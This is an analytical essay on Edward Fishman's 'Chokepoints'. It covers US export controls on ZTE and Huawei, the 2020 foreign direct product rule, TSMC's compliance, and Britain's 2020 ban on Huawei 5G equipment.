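# Edward Fishman's "Chokepoints" on Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

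## Fishman's argument and the Entity List, from ZTE to Huawei

In *Chokepoints: American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare* (2025), Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, recounts how the United States has used sanctions and export controls against Iran, Russia and China over the past two decades. Part of the book covers the first Trump administration's attempt to stop Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, from dominating fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. The administration put Huawei on an export blacklist in May 2019, which Fishman says had little effect. A year later it rewrote an old regulation to cover chips that foreign companies made with American technology.

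Fishman worked in government from 2011 to 2017. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Fishman now directs a centre for geoeconomics, Fishman served at the State Department on the Iran sanctions team, as the lead on Russia sanctions and on the Policy Planning Staff. Fishman was also a special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and to the Treasury's undersecretary for terrorism and financial intelligence. Fishman therefore knew the Iran and Russia campaigns from inside, but left before the one against Huawei began and relies on interviews and other people's books to describe it. The notes to *Chokepoints* cite conversations with Robert Lighthizer, Ivan Kanapathy and Nazak Nikakhtar, who all worked on the administration's tougher line towards China. For Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin's objections, the book draws mostly on a memoir by John Bolton, then national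 security advisor, and a book by two journalists. The account therefore leans somewhat to the hawks' side.

Fishman uses "chokepoint" to mean a part of the world economy that one state dominates and others cannot easily replace, such as the dollar or chipmaking tools. He set a stricter test in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. One country, or a group of close allies, must hold a dominant share of the market; buyers must have no short-term substitute; and the country must be able to hurt its target badly while doing little harm to itself. The blacklisting of Huawei had trouble meeting the conditions on substitutes and self-harm.

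### The lesson of Iran

Fishman's model for the Huawei campaign is an earlier one against Iranian banks, which the extract from his book in The Wire China describes at length. In 2006 the United States had almost no trade with Iran left to cut off. Stuart Levey, who ran the Treasury office where Fishman later worked, noticed that Iranian banks still depended on New York. When they paid a counterpart in Europe or Asia in dollars, the money often passed briefly through an American account. Some foreign banks removed the Iranian names from the payment records, which is a crime in the United States. Levey and his colleagues showed bank executives the evidence and warned them not to break American law. Within eighteen months nearly all the world's largest banks had stopped handling Iranian business, although neither their own governments nor the United Nations required it.

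Under President Obama, the pressure became more formal with secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned target even where their own law allows the deal. A company could do business with Iran or with America, but not both. Fishman's lesson is that companies everywhere, not just American ones, had to leave the Iranian market for the pressure to work, and that Washington could make them do it.

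It is less certain how far the lesson applies to chips. Zerden (2025), a former Treasury official, argues in the review *A Primer on 21st-Century Economic Weapons* that Fishman at times understates the work of prosecutors and financial regulators, who fined European banks billions of dollars for sanctions violations. Bankers had seen these penalties, but technology companies had no comparable experience. Zerden mentions a senior Biden official's remark that technology companies lagged behind the financial industry in complying with American law.

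### Two precedents

Huawei's smaller Chinese rival, ZTE, gave officials what Fishman's chapter title calls "the clue". In March 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, put ZTE on its Entity List. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Nobody may send items covered by those rules to a foreign company or body on the list without a licence, and the law firm Steptoe noted at the time that BIS would presume against granting one. About two weeks later BIS softened the measure with a temporary licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). The supply cutoff still brought ZTE forward to negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*.

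ZTE agreed to plead guilty in March 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*, the company shipped about $32 million of American-origin goods to Iran without licences between 2010 and 2016, and a team of some thirteen employees wiped the evidence from its databases during the investigation. The combined penalty was $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. ZTE also accepted a suspended seven-year denial order. A denial order is stricter than an Entity List entry because it forbids anyone to take part with the company in any export transaction subject to American rules.

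BIS activated that order on April 15, 2018. The U.S. Department of Commerce explained in *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) that ZTE had told the government it was disciplining the employees responsible but had paid them full bonuses. American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including the Qualcomm chips in its phones, according to JD Supra. Chan (2018) reported in *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban* that the company announced on May 9, less than four weeks after the order was activated, that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

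Four days later Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because too many jobs in China had been lost. The Commerce Department had insisted in April that the order had nothing to do with trade negotiations, but Fortune (2018) interpreted the reversal as a concession during those negotiations. ZTE paid a further $1 billion fine and resumed work that July. Later that month Congress gave up an attempt to undo the deal. So officials had learned that an export ban could stop a large Chinese technology company, and that the president might trade the ban away.

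The second precedent, "the validation" in Fishman's chapter title, was Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company preparing to enter the memory chip market, which three producers dominated. The American producer Micron accused it of obtaining stolen designs through UMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). BIS added Fujian Jinhua to the Entity List in October 2018, over Mnuchin's opposition, when the company was months from full-scale production. The company had halted production by the end of January 2019.

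In the criminal case, UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid $60 million, but a judge in California acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024. Fishman explains in a note to *Chokepoints* that prosecutors had not shown that the former Micron employees acted at Jinhua's direction. The listing may still have been lawful, because BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk to American interests. But the acquittal shows how much damage the government could do under that lower standard, five years before a court had weighed the evidence.

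Both precedents were also easier cases than they looked. ZTE bought its key parts from American suppliers, and Fujian Jinhua needed American machines to fit out a new factory. The export rules cover goods of American origin wherever they are, so in each case an order addressed mainly to American sellers was enough.

### The road to the Huawei listing

Officials feared becoming dependent on Huawei. 5G was supposed to connect factory robots, household goods and weapons as well as phones, and Huawei sold the base stations, antennas and switches at prices that Western rivals struggled to match. Fishman describes the danger that Chinese intelligence could read whatever passed through the equipment, and the danger that Beijing could one day shut down networks on which foreign cities and armies relied. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told reporters in January 2019 that the company would never do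 anything to harm any country. But the fear did not depend on proof of past sabotage, because it concerned the power China would hold once the equipment was in place. Fishman compares that power to the one the dollar gives the United States.

The cabinet could not agree on what to do. Lighthizer, the trade representative, and Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, wanted a break in economic relations with China. Mnuchin and Gary Cohn, director of the National Economic Council, both Goldman Sachs veterans, wanted access to the Chinese market. Matt Pottinger, the China expert on the National Security Council staff, had spent two years pushing the bureaucracy to treat China as an adversary, but found that much of it thought Huawei had already won in 5G. Kanapathy, who worked for Pottinger, recalled hearing from other agencies, "You can't stop Huawei." Even Britain, the closest American ally,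 was preparing to admit the company to its network. The Treasury was unwilling to act, so Pottinger turned to Wilbur Ross's Commerce Department, and the campaign against Huawei relied on export controls where the Iran campaign had relied on financial sanctions.

The legal case against Huawei also concerned Iran. On December 1, 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and Ren's daughter, at the request of American prosecutors, who suspected the company of evading sanctions through an Iranian affiliate. Meng and Huawei denied wrongdoing, as IEEE ComSoc noted in *Huawei's Revenue Hits Record $122 Billion in 2019 Despite U.S. Ban*. On the day of the arrest, Trump and Xi agreed in Buenos Aires to postpone the next round of American tariffs. China detained two Canadians within days, but the trade talks continued, and for five months the administration did not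 restrict Huawei's suppliers. Then, in early May 2019, Beijing struck out large parts of a 150-page draft agreement. Trump raised tariffs on May 10, and the Huawei listing took effect on May 16. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that hope of a trade deal had delayed the listing.

*Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), named Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, across 26 countries and territories. The affiliates included HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, which relied on foundries to make its chips. Exporters now needed a licence to supply the listed companies with any item covered by the regulations, and BIS would presume against granting it. The notice cites a 13-count indictment over Iran sanctions as an illustration, and its statement of reasons does not mention 5G. That does not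 contradict Fishman, since officials may well have chosen the ground that was easiest to document, but the evidence for the motive at the centre of his book comes from his interviews, not from the official text.

Four days after the listing took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed it. The *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed companies, for 90 days, to maintain existing networks, update phones already on the market, tell Huawei about security flaws and work with it on 5G standards. BIS renewed the licence repeatedly until August 2020. It also tightened the restrictions in August 2019 by adding 46 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List on the same terms as the original listing.

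The trade talks soon affected Huawei's case again. When Trump met Xi in Osaka at the end of June, Xi asked for relief for Huawei, and Trump announced that American companies could sell to it. Ross then narrowed the promise to sales that posed no threat to national security. Companies filed hundreds of applications, and the Commerce Department approved the first of them in November.

### Why the listing "hardly made a dent"

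Fishman writes that the listing "hardly made a dent" in Huawei's business, and he blames its limited reach more than its exceptions. Suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could keep selling to Huawei, and they picked up orders that American companies had lost. Among American chipmakers, those with factories at home suffered most, while competitors that had moved production abroad did well.

The reason is how the regulations treat foreign-made goods. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* explains that the listing covered items located in the United States and items of American origin anywhere. It covered a foreign-made item only if the item contained more than a minimum share of controlled American content, or was the direct product of American technology controlled for national security reasons. For China, the de minimis rule usually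 sets that share at 25 percent of the item's value, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

Take a chip that a foundry in Taiwan makes and sells for $100, with $12 of controlled American content in it:

$12 ÷ $100 × 100 = 12 percent

The chip's $12 of controlled content is below the $25 limit, so the American rules do not cover the chip and the foundry may ship it to Huawei without a licence.

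Two details in the Bureau of Industry and Security's instructions for this calculation make the gap wider than the example suggests. First, content counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence to go to the destination country even without the Entity List. If the same chip held $40 of American parts, $28 of which could ordinarily go to China without a licence, the controlled American share would still be 12 percent, even with Huawei as the customer. Second, and more important for chips, technology used to design or produce an item does not count as part of it. A foundry could therefore use American technology at every stage of production without adding to that share.

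Companies quickly found the gap. Micron resumed some shipments to Huawei in June 2019. Arm, the British firm whose designs underlie most phone processors, cut Huawei off in May but took it back in October after concluding that its own technology was of British origin. The dates favour Fishman's explanation over a rival one, that Trump's leniency saved Huawei. Micron was shipping again before the Osaka meeting, and the first new licences came only weeks before the end of the year, so the legal gap helped Huawei more than leniency did, at least in 2019.

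Huawei's overall results for that year support Fishman's claim. Huawei (2020) reported revenue of 858.8 billion yuan, up 19.1 percent, in accounts that KPMG audited, and it shipped 240 million smartphones. The regional figures in Converge Digest (2020) support the claim less well. The last column below shows the change in yuan, calculated from the growth rates.

| Region | 2019 revenue (billion yuan) | Growth | Change (billion yuan, approx.) |
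|---|---|---|---|
| China | 506.7 | +36.2% | +135 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 206.0 | +0.7% | +1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 70.5 | −13.9% | −11 |
| Americas | 52.5 | +9.6% | +5 |
| Whole company | 858.8 | +19.1% | +138 |

Huawei's business suffered, but Chinese customers made up for it, supplying about 98 percent of the company's revenue growth. Revenue from the rest of the world rose by less than 1 percent. Some of that difference must be due to Google, which suspended business with Huawei within days of the listing, because a phone without Google's apps is hard to sell in Europe but not in China. Profit growth also fell, to 5.6 percent from 25.1 percent the year before, according to China Daily (2020), and revenue was below the company's own projection.

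One year's accounts are a weak test in any case, because the listing was in force for only seven and a half months of 2019 and Huawei had stockpiled about a year's supply of some chips. But the administration's target was 5G, and the figures there support Fishman's argument. Revenue from network operators grew slowly, by 3.8 percent, and by October Huawei had signed some sixty commercial 5G contracts. Huawei still got its chips from Taiwan. To cut off that supply, officials needed a control that did not depend on the share of American parts, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) introduced one the following May.

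## The 2020 foreign direct product rule and TSMC

Officials settled on a new version of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which places some foreign-made products under American export controls because their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Unlike the de minimis rule, which depends on what is inside a product, the FDPR can cover a chip that contains no American parts.

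### A rule from 1959

The foreign direct product rule dates from May 1959 and took its modern form in 1996, according to Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022). *Out of Control* (Teter 2026), a comment in a Chicago law journal, groups the rule's conditions by product, American inputs, and destination. For six decades the rule was narrow because it limited all three. The product had to be of a type that the United States controls for national security reasons. Its maker had to have used American technology or software from the same category, or a plant built directly from such technology. The product also had to be bound for a country of security concern, a group that includes China, or for a state that supports terrorism.

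Fishman illustrates the old rule with missile components, which makes it sound more military than it was. Akin Gump describes the products it covered as mostly dual-use goods that the United States and its partners had agreed to control. Still, Teter points out that the government did not use the rule against ordinary commercial products, and the rule caused little controversy.

### How the Commerce Department revived it

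According to the extract from Fishman's book in The Wire China, the idea of using the rule against Huawei came from discussions between Commerce officials and lobbyists for the American chip industry. Because Trump disliked working with allies, they looked for a way to pressure Huawei's suppliers directly, and after some false starts they found the 1959 rule.

In June 2019, according to a Reuters report cited in the notes to *Chokepoints*, American chipmakers were quietly lobbying to ease the Huawei ban. The lobbyists' part in the new rule served the same interest. The chipmakers were losing orders to foreign competitors, and either lifting the ban or extending it to everyone else would end that disadvantage. The government later gave a similar reason in public, when it tightened the rule in August 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the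 Entity List* (2020) cited an "uneven playing field" for companies whose products the export rules already covered.

Fishman thinks the plan was sound because nearly all advanced chips depended on American intellectual property, design software and machine tools. American firms contributed 39 percent of the value in the chip supply chain and Chinese firms 6 percent. The notes to *Chokepoints* attribute the 39 percent figure to a January 2021 paper by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper came out eight months after the decision, so the figure supports Fishman's judgement but is not evidence of what officials knew at the time.

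The 39 percent share is also not quite the right measure. By Fishman's own test, a chokepoint requires a dominant share and buyers with no short-term substitute, and 39 percent leaves most of the value with companies elsewhere. Those conditions held, if at all, for particular products within the chain. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, made this narrower case in *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* (2020), a week after the rule took effect. He conceded that many kinds of chip technology were widely available, but argued that American firms still led in many of the best tools for designing and making high-end chips. He also named Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany as sources of advanced technology that China wanted. The plan would therefore work only as long as foundries could not replace American tools with tools from those countries.

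Fishman names several risks. Most companies had found it easy to choose America over Iran, but Huawei was a far larger customer, and China's economy was far larger than Iran's. Manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, and South Korea's Samsung would also have to choose. These manufacturers had less practice than banks in complying with American sanctions and more political influence at home. Beijing might also retaliate, and Huawei said publicly in March 2020 that the Chinese government would not "just stand by". Teter adds a slower danger, that foreign companies would become reluctant to rely on American technology.

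### The White House debate

In May 2020 Trump chaired a National Security Council meeting to debate the proposal. According to The Wire China extract, Attorney General William Barr argued hardest for it. Shortly before the meeting, the FBI, part of Barr's department, had told White House officials about a secret investigation. It had concluded that Huawei equipment on cell towers in the Midwest, near sensitive military sites, could intercept and even disrupt communications about American nuclear weapons. Barr argued more broadly that if Huawei built the next generation of the internet, China would gain more economic leverage than sanctions had ever given the United States. Fishman writes that this argument "carried the day".

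The evidence for this scene is uneven. Barr certainly made the argument about leverage, but the notes to *Chokepoints* trace the quoted words to a public speech on February 6, 2020, three months before the meeting. The notes cite a July 2022 CNN report for the FBI's findings, but give no source for the meeting. Fishman may have heard about it from one of the officials he interviewed, but a reader cannot tell who described it, or whether others in the room would agree that Barr settled the matter.

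The FBI's findings also support the rule only indirectly. Equipment already on American towers would keep working whether or not Huawei could buy new chips, and the government was dealing with that equipment separately. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, in November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission had stopped carriers from spending a federal subsidy on Huawei equipment, and Congress had passed a law authorizing $1 billion to help rural carriers replace it. The findings may have mattered more for their effect on Trump, who had offered Huawei relief the year before.

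Export Compliance Daily reported that a senior Commerce official described the rule to journalists on May 15 as closing a loophole in the 2019 listing. This is compatible with Fishman's account, since officials could have wanted to close the loophole because of what Barr and the FBI had told them. But the loophole is the only reason on the public record from that week.

### The test of May 15, 2020

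The new rule took effect on the day BIS released it. Steinfeld explains in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that BIS can extend the FDPR to particular companies or industries without action by Congress, and is legally exempt from the usual duty to consult the public first. BIS left the old rule in place and added a separate test for companies marked with a "footnote 1" on the Entity List. At that point, these companies were Huawei and its 114 listed foreign affiliates.

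The text in the Federal Register (2020) is dense, but a seller could work through it in four steps:

1. Whose design is it? The rule covered an item only if Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced or developed it, or if someone had made it directly from their technology or software.
2. Which American software or equipment did the maker use? There were two ways to meet this condition. If Huawei had drawn up a chip design with listed American design software, the design itself came under the export rules. If a foundry then made the chip, the chip came under them when the foundry used essential equipment that was itself a direct product of listed American technology or software. Testing equipment counted, and so did machines that a foreign company had built from American technology.
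3. Where is it going? The seller had to know that the item was destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate. In export law "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not escape by declining to ask.
4. What licence does it need? The seller had to apply to BIS, which would presume against granting the licence.

The listed technology and software fall under the electronics, computers and telecommunications categories. They include types that the United States controls without its partners, and Akin Gump concludes that the rule therefore reaches further than any other country's export controls.

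Suppose the $100 chip from the earlier example, with its $12 of controlled American content, is a HiSilicon phone processor. It is still below the de minimis limit, but it now needs a licence because Huawei's subsidiary designed it, the foundry in Taiwan made it with equipment derived from American technology, and the foundry knows who the customer is. It would need a licence even if the American content were worth nothing.

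BIS let foundries ship chips without a licence until September 14 if they had started making them before May 15. Ford also insisted that the presumption of denial did not mean the government would refuse every application.

If the Taiwanese company MediaTek designed the chip for general sale and Huawei bought it, the chip would fail the first step and the May rule would not apply, even though the foundry, the machines and the customer were the same. This limit fitted Ford's stated aim for the rule, which was to constrain Huawei's ability to design the best chips and have them made. In The Wire China, Fishman says the new rule could ban chip sales to Huawei from anywhere in the world as long as American technology had gone into making the chips. That describes the rule as BIS rewrote it three months later, not the May version.

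### The August amendment

From August 17, 2020, the rule covered chips from a plant with the relevant equipment "no matter from whose design", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so MediaTek's chip now needed a licence too. BIS also widened the third step to cover chips sent to companies other than Huawei, if the seller knew that the chips would go into any part or equipment that Huawei produced, purchased or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the transaction. A foundry therefore could not avoid the rule by sending chips to another company assembling phones for Huawei.

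| | Before 2020 | From May 15, 2020 | From August 17, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Types controlled for national security | Items designed by Huawei or made from its technology | Any item |
| American input | Technology or software controlled for national security, or a plant built from such technology | Listed technology or software, or equipment made from it | The same |
| Destination | Countries of security concern or supporters of terrorism | Huawei and listed affiliates | Anything Huawei makes, buys or orders, and any deal to which it is a party |
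| Licence policy for Huawei | Presumption of denial from May 2019 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, but case by case below 5G |

BIS had received eleven comments on the May rule. Some commenters pointed out ways in which Huawei could still buy chips made with American technology. Others complained that a chip often has several designers, so a seller could not easily tell whether Huawei was one of them. BIS solved both problems by making the rule apply regardless of who designed the chip.

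BIS was less accommodating on other requests. An industry association asked it to exempt older and less sensitive chips, such as radio components made with processes on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. Another commenter argued that if the goal was to stop Huawei from designing its own chips, the government should let it buy American ones instead. BIS replied that the presumption of denial would apply to both American and foreign chips. By August, the government was trying to control Huawei's purchases of chips as well as its designs.

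In its one concession, BIS said it would consider applications case by case if the items could support only telecommunications below the 5G level, such as 4G. Although 5G had not appeared in the statement of reasons for the 2019 listing, the official text now used it as the dividing line. This is useful evidence about motive, since it is what one would expect if Fishman is right about the campaign's purpose.

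The published extract omits the August amendment, so someone who reads only the extract will think the May rule reached further than it did. *Chokepoints* itself covers the amendment, and its notes cite the official text under the phrase "closed the loopholes". The notes also cite reports that MediaTek sought permission later in August to supply Huawei and that Samsung was preparing to stop selling it chips. The amendment mattered so much to both companies because their own chips had not depended on a Huawei design.

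### What TSMC did

The May rule was enough to cover TSMC, because TSMC made the chips that HiSilicon designed. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple and brought in upward of 15 percent of its revenue, according to The Wire China extract. If TSMC obeyed the rule, it would lose about 15 percent of its sales at most. But it needed American software and machine tools to run its factories, and it could lose much of the rest if it broke the rule and the United States cut off its access to them.

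Nikkei Asia reported on May 18, three days after the rule took effect, that TSMC had halted new orders from Huawei. On June 9, the Financial Times reported that TSMC was moving to comply with the American controls, and Bloomberg reported that the company was confident of replacing any orders it lost. The notes to *Chokepoints* cite all three articles. If TSMC's confidence was justified, obeying the rule would cost it much less than 15 percent of its revenue.

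On May 14, the day before the rule was announced, the New York Times reported that TSMC would build a chip factory in the United States, a $12 billion project in Arizona. The timing is suggestive but does not by itself show that the two decisions were part of a bargain.

### How far the comparison with secondary sanctions holds

Fishman writes that the new rule "would function much like secondary sanctions", which is a fair description of its practical effect. TSMC was a foreign company selling foreign-made goods to a foreign customer. Washington did not need Taiwan's government to join in. It forced TSMC to choose between Huawei, its second-largest customer, and access to American technology, which was worth more to it. Washington had earlier used the same approach with banks, whose access to the dollar was worth more than their Iranian business.

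The comparison is weaker in law. Secondary sanctions punish a company for dealing with a target, even if the deal has no connection to the United States, while the FDPR requires a licence for a particular item because of the tools used to make it. The rule did not legally require TSMC to choose between selling to Huawei and buying American technology, which is how Fishman describes its position. If TSMC had owned a production line free of the listed technology, it could have supplied Huawei from that line and kept buying American machines for the others. With a licence, it could have supplied Huawei from any line. Commercially, TSMC did face the choice Fishman describes, because an advanced foundry had no such line and could not expect a licence. TSMC would have risked its access to American tools only by breaking the rule, since BIS could then have issued a denial order like the one that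 stopped ZTE.

A better legal parallel is Fishman's own earlier example, Stuart Levey's campaign of warnings to banks, where American law applied because dollar payments passed through accounts in New York. Akin Gump makes a similar comparison, saying that sanctions rules reach abroad mainly through the dollar and the FDPR through technology and equipment. But the link to the United States is weaker for chips, because TSMC's machines were in Taiwan and some may never have been in America.

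BIS has since made the rule somewhat more like a sanction. Akin Gump describes guidance from October 2021 for manufacturers that buy chips for use in Huawei's products. Such a manufacturer must confirm that its supplier obtained a licence, or obtain one itself. Otherwise it may break the law by buying or storing the chips, even if it never used an American tool.

The United States' right to regulate such sales is disputed. The main justification is the protective principle in international law, which lets a state act beyond its borders against threats to its security. Teter accepts that this principle could support controls on a short list of companies that are themselves a threat, and says that Huawei at first seemed to belong on such a list. Teter objects to a rule that does not limit which products it covers, because it can apply to old tablets and robot vacuum cleaners as easily as to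 advanced chips. By that standard, the May rule, which was confined to Huawei's own designs, is easier to defend than the August one. But foreign governments have no effective court in which to challenge either version, and Teter expects companies that sue in the United States to lose, so TSMC had little to gain by resisting.

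## What the rule did to Huawei and to Britain's 5G plans

Fishman's main evidence that the rule worked comes from Britain. The British government resisted American pressure over Huawei for more than a year, then banned the company's 5G equipment two months after the rule appeared.

### Two refusals

Prime Minister Theresa May approved a role for Huawei in Britain's 5G network on April 23, 2019. The news leaked to the Daily Telegraph before anyone had told Washington. Within days, Pottinger flew to London to argue against the decision. According to The Wire China extract, an official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, later complained that Pottinger "just shouted" and took no interest in Britain's analysis. Pottinger denied raising his voice. He left convinced that the decision was political, because Britain was leaving the European Union and wanted China as a partner.

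Britain had a better technical case than Pottinger acknowledged. Since 2010 it had run a scheme to manage the risk from Huawei, mainly through a centre in Banbury that Huawei owned and paid for. Staff there examined the company's products under the direction of what is now the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). British intelligence also thought it could manage the risk, according to a book by the journalist Richard Kerbaj described in the South China Morning Post's *Behind-the-scenes book reveals US-Britain battle over Huawei 5G*.

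Boris Johnson, May's successor, kept to the decision. When Trump called on January 24, 2020, to ask him to reverse it, Johnson refused, and Trump accused him of "betrayal" and slammed down the phone. Four days later, Britain announced that Huawei could play a limited role (Seal and Morales, 2020, *U.K. refuses to ban Huawei from its 5G mobile networks*).

In the extract, Fishman writes that Britain let Huawei build the "backbone" of the network, which overstates what Johnson's government allowed. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, the January policy kept Huawei out of the core, which processes and stores sensitive data. It also limited the company to 35 percent of the access network, the masts and base stations that connect phones. Witnesses quoted in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) thought 35 percent was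 close to the share Huawei already had. The NCSC told the same committee that cyber security alone could not justify a complete ban.

### How the rule changed Britain's advice

The government announced a new review on May 24, nine days after the rule took effect. Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that his agency had immediately seen the rule as "potentially a material change in the facts".

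The NCSC's July summary supports Fishman's contrast between the 2019 listing and the 2020 rule. The agency says Huawei coped with the listing partly because of the de minimis limit and partly because it had stockpiled the parts that the listing did cover. The stockpile gave Huawei time to redesign its products, often by replacing American chips with chips from HiSilicon. The NCSC had considered all this in January and still thought the risk manageable. But the May rule blocked the HiSilicon chips, so Huawei could no longer rely on them to replace American ones.

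The NCSC expected shortages within three to twelve months, although Huawei offered to reserve five years' worth of equipment for two British operators. The agency worried more about whether it could vouch for Huawei's future equipment. Huawei might redesign its equipment around another company's general-purpose chips, but this would be a major engineering task, and the NCSC had little confidence in Huawei's software engineering. The agency also warned that the United States could easily block this option, which BIS did five weeks later with the August amendment. Huawei might instead develop chips without American technology, but the NCSC said people would normally discuss such a project "in terms of decades, rather than months".

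The rule also interfered with the inspections. The Banbury centre was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei apparently could not send it the affected equipment or designs. The inspections were Britain's main safeguard, and American officials had already thought Britain too confident that it could contain the risk.

On July 14 Britain banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Telefónica, which owned the country's largest mobile operator, had already agreed to avoid Huawei. Fishman writes that the move would cost Britain some £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years. But Dowden (2020), in *2020 Statement on Huawei*, where the minister responsible announced the ban to Parliament, gave those figures as totals that included the limits set in January:

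| Decision | Added cost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| January limits on Huawei | Up to £1 billion | One year |
| July ban on new purchases | Up to £500 million | One year |
| Removal by 2027 | Hundreds of millions of pounds | Not given separately |
| Total | Up to £2 billion | Two to three years |

About half the cost therefore came from a policy that Britain had adopted before the rule existed. The estimates may also be too high. BT, one of the biggest users of Huawei equipment, expected to meet the new requirements within the £500 million it had already set aside for the old ones. Ericsson, a rival supplier that stood to gain from the ban, reportedly disputed the figures.

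The extract also says that operators had until 2027 to remove Huawei equipment from their "older systems". In fact the deadline applied to 5G, and the UK government dealt separately with older networks and fixed broadband. It later made the 2027 deadline a legal requirement.

### The rule or Hong Kong?

In Fishman's account, the British government "wavered" after the rule and made up its mind only when Xi imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on June 30. British ministers gave the rule much more weight. Dowden told Parliament that the decision was about network security, "specifically in the light of those new US sanctions", and mentioned Hong Kong only as a separate disagreement with China. A week later, in the hearing recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK telecommunications infrastructure and the UK’s domestic capability* (2020), he called the sanctions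 "the principal and overriding consideration". He added that the ministers who took the decision would naturally have had wider geopolitics in mind.

Ministers still wanted to trade with China, which gave them a reason to prefer the technical explanation. In private they apparently gave a different one. An Observer report reprinted in the Taipei Times (2020) found that officials had told Huawei the ban was partly "geopolitical" and followed heavy pressure from Trump. They also gave the company the impression that Britain might reconsider if Trump lost the election. Even this report suggests that Washington mattered more than Hong Kong. Redwood (2020), a Conservative member of Parliament, called the American measure the "immediate trigger" in *National resilience* and listed Hong Kong among several other influences.

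The rule was probably enough to stop Britain buying new Huawei equipment, but politics better explains why the July decision also set a deadline for removing equipment already installed. The ban on new purchases followed directly from the NCSC's advice about equipment made after the rule, but the NCSC found that the rule did not affect the maintenance of installed equipment. Dowden said the government set the removal deadline because members of Parliament wanted Huawei out of 5G altogether. Hong Kong may well have strengthened that demand.

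The Council on Foreign Relations called the ban "an important win for the White House", though Britain acted on a forecast, before the rule had caused any shortage on its networks.

### Huawei's losses and recovery

Huawei's annual reports show a sharp fall after its stockpiles ran down, then a slow recovery:

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% |
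| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | +0.9% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | +9.6% |
| 2024 | 862.1 | +22.4% |

Phones account for most of the fall. The rule did far more damage to them than to Huawei's 5G equipment, which the administration had set out to stop. Huawei shipped 240 million smartphones in 2019, and market researchers put the figure at about 189 million in 2020 and about 35 million in 2021. Some of the drop came from the sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020, but Huawei said it was selling Honor because it could not get the parts it needed. Revenue from consumer products halved in 2021, from 482.9 billion to 243.4 billion yuan, while revenue from network operators fell by only 7 percent.

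Part of the reason is that a base station can use older chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, cites an account that Huawei rebuilt its 5G base stations around 28-nanometre chips instead of 7-nanometre ones. A smaller number means a more advanced process, which fits more transistors on a chip. The older chips are bulkier and use more power, which is a manageable problem in a base station but can make a phone impractical.

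By 2024 Huawei's revenue was slightly above its 2019 level, before adjusting for inflation. That is an impressive recovery for a company that many people had expected to collapse, but Huawei had been growing by 19 percent a year before the rule.

### Chips from SMIC and from TSMC

Huawei's phone business began to recover in 2023 with the Mate 60. Its 7-nanometre processor came from SMIC, China's leading foundry, and the phone reportedly performed about as well as American 5G models. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the phone contained no American technology. Even if that is true of its parts, SMIC relied on foreign suppliers to make its advanced chips. It could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it imported more of the older type from the Dutch company ASML. SMIC also gets fewer usable chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Huawei did not have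 to do without American technology entirely, because a Chinese foundry with imported machines was willing to supply it. The Mate 60 therefore does not refute the NCSC's forecast about working without that technology.

Huawei also obtained chips made by TSMC, even though the rule had cut off that supply. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI processor, and found a TSMC chip inside. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, so TSMC notified the Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

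The case exposed a weakness in the rule, which depended on the seller knowing where its chips were going. An intermediary could get around the rule by hiding the real customer, unless the foundry had reason to be suspicious.

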